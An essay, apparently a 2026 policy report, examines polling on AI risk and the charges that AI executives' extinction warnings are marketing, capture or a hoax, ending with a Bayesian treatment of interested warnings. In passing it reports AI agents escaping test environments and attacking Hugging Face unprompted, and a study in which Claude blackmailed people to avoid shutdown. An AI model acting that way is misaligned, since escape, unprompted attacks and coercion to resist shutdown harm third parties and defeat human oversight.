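Large majorities of Americans want outside oversight of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults questioned in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. The University of Pennsylvania centre recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes its results more reliable than those of polls whose respondents volunteer.

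People may want strict rules because they think AI companies are untrustworthy, so wanting regulation doesn't imply trust in the person who proposes it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked 2,000 adults who should determine how advanced AI develops. AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

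The CBS poll also found that 67% of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not make sure AI is used appropriately. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, though most still wanted new regulations.

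### Salience

The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

The Argument also reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a leading issue, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 in 27) ranked AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes these figures approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity apparently made little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

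It is too harsh to say that voters don't care about AI, because they could pick only two issues and AI had to compete with everything else in their lives. Pollsters get very different answers when they ask about importance without making people choose. According to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. AI may also have become more prominent in voters' minds since June. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

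People who rarely think about AI have probably never wondered why Amodei gives warnings, so they make up an answer when a pollster asks. Annenberg questioned most of its panel twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. Opinions on local data centres were less stable, at 0.55, and opposition to them rose from 49% to 61% in those months. Answers about the motives of AI executives are unlikely to be much more stable.

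### How wording moves the answers

In the spring of 2023, for example, the polling firm YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, then asked whether they supported a pause. The question didn't mention any opponents of the pause, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later polled about 2,400 Americans on a pause, using more neutral wording that acknowledged disagreement, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed.

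Unlike the other survey, Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which a fifth of people chose. That could explain why support was lower. But a neutral answer should draw people from both sides, so it can't easily explain why opposition nearly doubled. So naming only supporters probably made the pause look less controversial than it was.

The choice of answers matters just as much. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 47% of respondents preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found much the same, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Public First offered no option to slow down, and 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, against 31% who wanted to continue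 for the benefits. The Future of Life Institute asked about an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and just under two-thirds were in favour. A campaigner can cite the institute's figure to show that Americans support a pause, and an opponent can cite Quinnipiac's 30% to show that they don't.

Questions about extinction vary too. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought it was "likely". In Politico's, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and in Quinnipiac's, 73% were at least somewhat concerned. Some of the difference may come from timing, since The Argument's poll was taken before the September warnings. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could honestly answer that it isn't likely, that the risk is moderate and that they are very concerned.

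### Parties, age groups and other countries

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, but the gap depends heavily on the question. It was widest in the Associated Press poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. It was nearly as wide on whether the risks are very serious, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). It was much narrower on whether to put safety or innovation first, in *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters. It was narrowest on strict regulation, in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

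| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI development should pause (Landymore; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Anadolu Agency; Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
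| AI companies want to give themselves more power (CBS News) | 83% | 75% | 8 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers University) | 62% | 57% | 5 |

Annenberg and Rutgers both asked about regulation, but Annenberg found a partisan gap of 22 points and Rutgers found one of 5. This is probably because Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, which in 2026 meant judging a Republican administration. Rutgers also found that the parties had reversed positions on whether AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. The presidency had changed hands in between, which probably influenced some respondents' answers.

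Among ordinary people, Democrats are slightly more likely than Republicans to think that AI companies want power, with a gap of 8 points. However, the politicians who attack AI warnings most loudly are Republicans.

Younger Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones but, if anything, slightly less suspicious of AI companies' motives. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In CBS's poll, 71% of people under 30 said AI companies wanted more power for themselves, compared with 79% of the oldest group.

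All these polls are American, and Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries surveyed and 16% in South Korea. Because those figures measure worry, they don't show whether people in other countries would be more or less likely than Americans to describe a warning as marketing.

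### The public compared with commentators and officials

About one in four American adults said AI leaders' warnings were marketing, and roughly twice as many thought the leaders meant them. Opinion pages can easily give a different impression, because columnists are paid to find an angle that others have missed, and saying that the leaders are sincere makes for a weak column. In October, for example, Serazio (2026) argued in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that extinction warnings can double as advertisements for the technology's extraordinary power. Landymore described the sceptics as "a loud minority", which seems right for those who call the warnings marketing.

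President Trump's dismissal of the danger isn't typical even of his supporters. In the Politico poll, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and 44% wanted a pause, while 40% wanted to continue. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure.

Officials who think the warnings are marketing still matter out of proportion to their number because they have power over policy. A president, for example, can veto a bill. A voter who shares the suspicion and ranks AI well below the cost of living will probably do nothing about it.

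## The accusations made against AI warnings, and the replies

Critics of AI warnings make five main accusations. They say that the speakers are advertising their products, that they are distracting the public from harms AI already causes, that they want regulatory capture, that rich donors have paid for the alarm, or that the warnings are a hoax. An answer to one accusation may not answer the others. For example, proof that Dario Amodei believes his own warnings would refute the claim that they are a hoax, but not the claim that they help him sell AI.

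### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and added that his post was "not a marketing stunt". Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. These readers had been primed for his warning, since both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

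Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), then publicly backed Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw this as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A gaffe seems more likely, because few companies would choose to tell investors that they have no such plan.

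Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every leading laboratory let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic would do at once. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

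Amodei's rivals agreed with him, which surprised many people. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) collected the endorsements in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, an article for the Indian site Newslaundry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought Amodei's essay pointed towards "the right path forward".

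President Trump responded on Monday 14 September with posts that called the idea of AI "taking over the World" a hoax and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Basu reported that Trump assured thousands of technology executives and investors over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

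Fifteen days later, Trump gathered the same industry leaders at the White House to sign a safety agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

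### Who was behind the backlash

Between Coxon's post and the accord, many accounts on X attacked the people giving the warnings. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) tried to find out who the attackers were. Using keyword searches and AI tools, Johnston collected over 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, is a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

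Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome. Johnston names the White House, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Marc Andreessen's investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and several political groups that oppose AI regulation, some of which the firm helps to fund. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

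Johnston's evidence is fairly good on who was posting but weak on whether they were coordinating. He went looking for accounts that promoted the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of the scepticism on X came from them. A sudden spike would also be expected without coordination, given that Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies over safety, so he belongs to the movement these accounts were attacking. He concedes that safety groups are numerous and well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". The same searches on the accounts that spread Coxon's warning would probably also turn up shared funders and friends.

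### Danger talk as advertising

Saying that a product could end civilisation also implies that it is very powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks this makes the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". AI companies need enormous sums from investors long before they can show matching profits, and an investor might reason that a technology able to wipe out humanity "can surely handle some work emails".

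Serazio's best evidence is what followed the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and many other signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems. The companies kept building, and investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars. This shows that the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but not that the warnings attracted them, since models that could write working software would probably have attracted money anyway.

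Some of Serazio's other research points the other way. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the commercials, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. So AI companies don't seem to think that warning households about extinction would help sell their products. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus did include a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, so the warning may be there more for legal reasons than for marketing.

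About 26% of Americans call the warnings marketing, and many of them presumably mean that the executives are insincere. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, and his claim is instead about the warnings' effects, whatever the speaker intends. Coxon's insistence that he was not performing a marketing stunt therefore doesn't answer Serazio. Evidence that the warnings put customers and investors off would be a better answer.

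### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, is one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. When the 2023 letter appeared, she and three colleagues replied that it dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. On this view, talk of extinction takes attention away from people who are suffering now and lets companies present themselves as guardians against a future machine instead of answering for their present conduct.

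Other critics point to a different present danger. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, a personal essay, the software engineer Duncan (2026) argues that the risk worth worrying about is cheap, AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure. He also makes the accusation of capture, arguing that a handful of companies are using the fear of superintelligence to lock everyone else out of the technology.

Researchers tested the claim that extinction talk crowds out other worries on ordinary readers and found little sign of it. Axios also observed that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation, which points the same way. But neither finding is much evidence about legislators, whose time is limited. A Senate committee that spends its week on superintelligence can't spend it on data theft, and an experiment on newspaper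 readers wouldn't detect that.

Amodei is also harder to accuse of distraction than someone who talks only about extinction, because his September essay lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption alongside the loss of control over AI. Duncan and Amodei both worry about AI-powered hacking, though they disagree about who would do it and whether Anthropic is part of the solution. But Amodei's list leaves out most of what Gebru and her colleagues complained about, including how companies obtain their data and how much power they hold.

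### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". A complicated safety law might cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue but put a start-up that can't afford the lawyers out of business. So a large company can benefit from a law that costs it money, as long as its competitors lose more.

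*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the quarrel that resulted. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his firm had invested in it. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Musk sided with Sacks, eleven months before he wrote that Amodei was right. Amodei published a long statement rebutting "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies, and stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. Sacks denied targeting the company and noted that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use.

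Sacks could point to Anthropic's lobbying. The company opposed a federal proposal to block states from regulating AI for ten years, and it was the only major laboratory to support SB 53, a California AI safety law. But SB 53 requires more transparency from the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, not from the start-ups that Sacks thought Anthropic was trying to stifle.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, made a stronger version of the case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He pointed out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rule would cost Anthropic almost nothing and its rivals rather more. Karpf was also unimpressed by the plan to put evaluators inside the laboratories, which Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires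 it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of what the people around her earn will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf thought the arrangement looked more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop, than like banking supervision.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei asks governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits. But Karpf could point to Amodei's claim in the September essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei presumably meant that no company would be punished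 for being careful, but an arrangement that lets every company keep its place is most attractive to the leader, which by Karpf's account was Anthropic.

Safety measures can also help large companies without anyone planning it. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence was driving decisions that made AI less transparent and more concentrated. Reason is a libertarian magazine whose writers tend to expect this of regulation, but some people who worry about extinction share the concern. In *ai regulation is unsafe*, an older discussion on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that supporters of regulation had hardly thought about how regulatory capture might make the danger worse. He said they usually argue that regulation is terrible but a world without it is even more doomed. That argument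 doesn't address what to do if the regulated companies end up writing the rules.

If the September warnings were a scheme for regulatory capture, they had achieved very little by the end of the month. The White House accord was voluntary and created no legal barriers for start-ups. It was also much closer to the self-regulation Karpf feared than to the binding rules Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking.

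### A campaign paid for by donors

In November 2025 Sacks offered another theory, in which the money came from outside the companies. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His colleague Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had already complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". Both phrases resemble the "censorship-industrial complex" that the Twitter Files had described three years earlier.

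Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, which Roytburg (2025) summarises in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and she traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She estimates that they have spent over $1 billion on reducing existential risk from AI, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

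Nobody in Roytburg's account seriously disputes that the money exists. Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz organisation that Weiss-Blatt identifies as by far the largest donor, replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics make out. He added that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. He is right, but fifty organisations that warn of extinction are still weaker evidence than they appear if the same foundation pays most of their salaries.

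Sacks needed to show that the money had changed public opinion, but he had much less evidence for this. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely people criticise a technology their government promotes. Adelstein also pointed out that most Americans' fears, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, are not the ones the billionaires fund. It would be odd for a donor-funded campaign about "Godlike" AI to leave so much of the public worried about these other problems instead.

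### A hoax

Trump's accusation is the most sweeping because calling the warnings a hoax implies both that they are false and that someone is spreading them in bad faith. According to Basu, Trump put fears of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is fair, but business leaders do sometimes ask for regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal control, and smaller rivals complained that it would lock in the company's lead. If AI executives were making a similar calculation, that would be regulatory capture. If the rules really would bankrupt their companies, the simplest explanation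 is that the executives are frightened. Neither explanation involves a hoax, since a company that knew the danger was imaginary would have no reason to ask for rules that would ruin it.

Trump's other statements also fit the word badly. In the same series of posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies there was something to stop. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

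It is more reasonable to doubt Amodei's forecast. He acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he predicts that a similar swarm could take over the internet within a year. Huang, for instance, has described the risks as overblown. He has an interest of his own, since he sells the chips that AI companies run on, but his position requires only that Amodei is mistaken.

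### The same charge from left and right

Critics on the left and the right often describe a similar scheme but disagree about who is running it. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, published in the newsletter Oligarch Watch, Legum (2026) found Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Sacks also thinks Anthropic's talk of safety is a cover, but he blames the company, its allies on the left, and a network of donors and former Biden officials, and he fears they will get the regulation they ask for. Legum and Karpf are suspicious of technology executives, including Musk and Altman, and fear that these executives will escape regulation by appearing to ask for it.

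This makes the accusation very hard to answer in public. If Amodei supports a strict law with a powerful regulator, he gives Karpf what he wants and confirms what Sacks suspects. Supporting a voluntary accord does roughly the opposite. Amodei seems to know he can't please everyone, since he wrote in September that Anthropic's work on risk "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

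### Is it a corporate plot?

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the stories about advertising, distraction and capture are all "clearly false". He gives three reasons: experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

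To show that outside experts agree, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory implies.

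Some of these witnesses are less independent than Alexander suggests. Hinton left Google only in 2023, the year he began campaigning. Alexander lists Paul Christiano among the people who left the industry, but Axios reported in September that Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Even when the witnesses agree on an estimate, it is still a guess. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to produce a sensible one.

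Better evidence comes from outsiders who want more than the companies are offering. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a research group. Lifland (2026) gives the group's view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*: AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal, and making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If Anthropic had invented the danger for commercial reasons, outsiders would probably not keep demanding remedies that would hurt it much more than its own proposals would. But the disagreement also supports Karpf, because it shows that Amodei has chosen a remedy his company can accept.

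Alexander's historical argument is the strongest of the three. He links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the subject. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about companies racing each other and hoped to get them to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "How do we win?" Other leaders have similar records. Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wrote early in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.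 Both helped found OpenAI that December.

This makes it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fears to sell shares in 2026. But the remedy he favours changed as his company's position did. In his September essay he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when Anthropic was a small challenger to OpenAI. He came to support it when Anthropic was in the lead. His explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, which is plausible. A suspicious listener could instead conclude that he changed his mind because slowing down now suited Anthropic, and his statements from 2013 can't settle which explanation is right.

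The argument that a plot would be foolish is weaker. The September warnings did bring Anthropic a lot of trouble, including the president's hostility and Senator Bernie Sanders's promise to introduce a bill banning superintelligence. But executives sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and capture isn't obviously foolish, as Philip Morris's experience shows. A company can also benefit from a warning it never planned as a strategy.

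Karpf grants most of what Alexander sets out to prove. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he makes no such allowance for Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei was worried enough to write 3,800 words about slowing down but "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, by contrast, said at the end of September that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The comparison shows how little follows from sincerity alone, since Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, yet Altman announced the delay.

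Sincere people can also reason their way to doing what a self-interested person would do. Buterin, one of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list, makes this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to a different essay by Alexander. Alexander had defended a plan in which the more responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin compares this with an American technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic plan. He writes that the tone is completely different, but that both plans rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. Amodei denies that this is his strategy and says he wants to show other companies that responsible practices are possible, so that they copy them. Yet he admits in his November essay that this works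 better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Alexander is right that there is no good evidence of a plot, but this shouldn't reassure anyone very much, as Karpf rightly argues. Amodei's sincerity is a reason to take his account of the danger seriously, but his remedy still has to be judged on its merits. Samrat X and Sharma, writing from India, reach a similar position. They propose a camp for people who think that AI may kill us all and that the AI bosses may also be trying to fool us.

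### Does danger talk cause the distrust?

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whose company DeepLearning.AI sells courses in the subject, thinks the warnings have damaged his field. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, a letter to his readers, he blames much of the hype on leading AI companies, which he thinks wanted to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He also warns colleagues against exaggerating to win laws that "stymie competing products". He gives the example of an Anthropic study in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Ng says skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, but news coverage left many people thinking the behavior had arisen naturally.

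Ng cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. Sacks pointed to a similar gap. Both men blame alarmists, by which Sacks means donors and campaigners and Ng means the companies themselves. Neither comparison shows that warnings caused the gap, and Ng gives other causes in his letter, such as fear of layoffs and the suspicion that "higher productivity" means more money for the boss.

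Amodei replied in August 2026 by blaming a decades-old "crisis of trust". He doubts that cheerful marketing would end it, because most people now think that promises to cure cancer are deceptive. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work. He considers the failure to deliver such benefits the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own. Ng would agree with much of this, since he also wants the industry to win trust by building things that help people.

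The timing supports Amodei if Axios is right that Americans had soured on AI over jobs and electricity bills well before they heard much about extinction. But that earlier distrust doesn't answer Ng's narrower complaint. Three months before Coxon resigned, more than a quarter of American voters already thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and concerns about jobs and electricity bills can't explain that belief.

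## Judging how much an interested party's warning should count

Dario Amodei can be sincere and still run a company that might gain from alarm. A listener who accepts both points has to decide how far his warnings should change her mind. She shouldn't ignore them just because he has an interest, since a roofer who would be paid to fix a leak can still be right that there is one.

### How far a warning should move a listener

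Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in response to new evidence. Applied to a warning, it rests on one comparison: how likely is this speaker to give the warning if the danger is real, and how likely if it isn't? The warning is evidence of danger only so far as the speaker would be less likely to give it if the danger were not real. In terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

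Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then hears a warning from a speaker who profits from alarm. This speaker would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, but also 60% of the time if it were not. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds rise to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.

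A disinterested speaker might raise a false alarm only 10% of the time. Dividing 90 by 10 gives 9, so her odds rise to 9 to 4 and she should think the danger about 69% likely, although she has heard the same words. Now suppose the profiting speaker loses something by warning people, and that this cuts the false alarms from 60% to 30%. She should then think the danger about 43% likely.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's belief, starting from 20% |
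|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Profits from alarm, but warning is costly | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% |

All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI executives would raise a false alarm. Much of the quarrel over Amodei's motives is about that rate. A listener who puts it at 20% instead of 60% should end up 53% confident that the warning is true. The listener's starting confidence also matters. Someone who began at 5% should reach only 32% after hearing the disinterested speaker, so two reasonable people can hear the same warning and still disagree.

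A speaker who would warn whether or not there was danger gives no information, so the listener's estimate stays at 20%. "They would say that anyway" is therefore a good reason to ignore the warning, but not to feel reassured. Similarly, a smoke alarm that rings all the time is useless for detecting a fire, but its ringing isn't evidence that there is no fire. A warning should lower the listener's estimate only if the speaker warns more often when there is no danger than when there is, which would be odd even for a cynical speaker.

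### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice or commitment from the speaker. Jacob Coxon's assurance that his resignation post was not a marketing stunt is cheap talk, even if it was honest, because someone carrying out a stunt would have written the same thing.

Conditional offers can carry nearly as little risk for the company making them. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic once suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. The leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down". He may be wrong about what Anthropic wanted, but the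 offer doesn't show that he is, because a company with no intention of slowing down could have safely made the same offer if it expected its rivals never to meet the conditions.

A costly signal is an act that demands more sacrifice than an insincere speaker would accept. The sacrifice has to deter insincere speakers more than sincere ones. In the example, if it also halved the honest warnings, from 90% to 45%, the ratio would return to 1.5 and the listener's estimate to 27%. Threatening to ruin every employee who speaks out might therefore make warnings rarer without making them more convincing.

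No sacrifice can rule out honest mistakes. Suppose that 10 points of the profiting speaker's 60% are honest errors and the other 50 are salesmanship. A large enough sacrifice could remove all the salesmanship, but the errors would remain, and the listener's confidence could rise no higher than 69%. To be more confident, she would need evidence about AI itself instead of about the speaker.

### Researchers who gave up shares

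Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said.

If Coxon had wanted to make money from Anthropic, he would have waited. He could have posted the same warning two months later, in early November, shortly before the company's shares began trading on the 19th. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars by not waiting, though Mills gives no figure. This is good evidence that he wasn't trying to push up Anthropic's share price.

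It is weaker evidence against other motives. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which could gain value if frightening talk makes AI seem powerful, although accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be an unlikely way to promote it. Someone who wanted fame might also have thought the sacrifice worthwhile, given how many people read the post.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His sacrifice is therefore evidence that he sincerely believed his forecast, not that he had witnessed misconduct. Mills points out that other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Those resignations cost the researchers less, so they are weaker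 evidence of sincerity.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is better in some ways. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Gizmodo reported that some had a week to accept the terms or forfeit their equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that the shares were at least 85% of his family's wealth.

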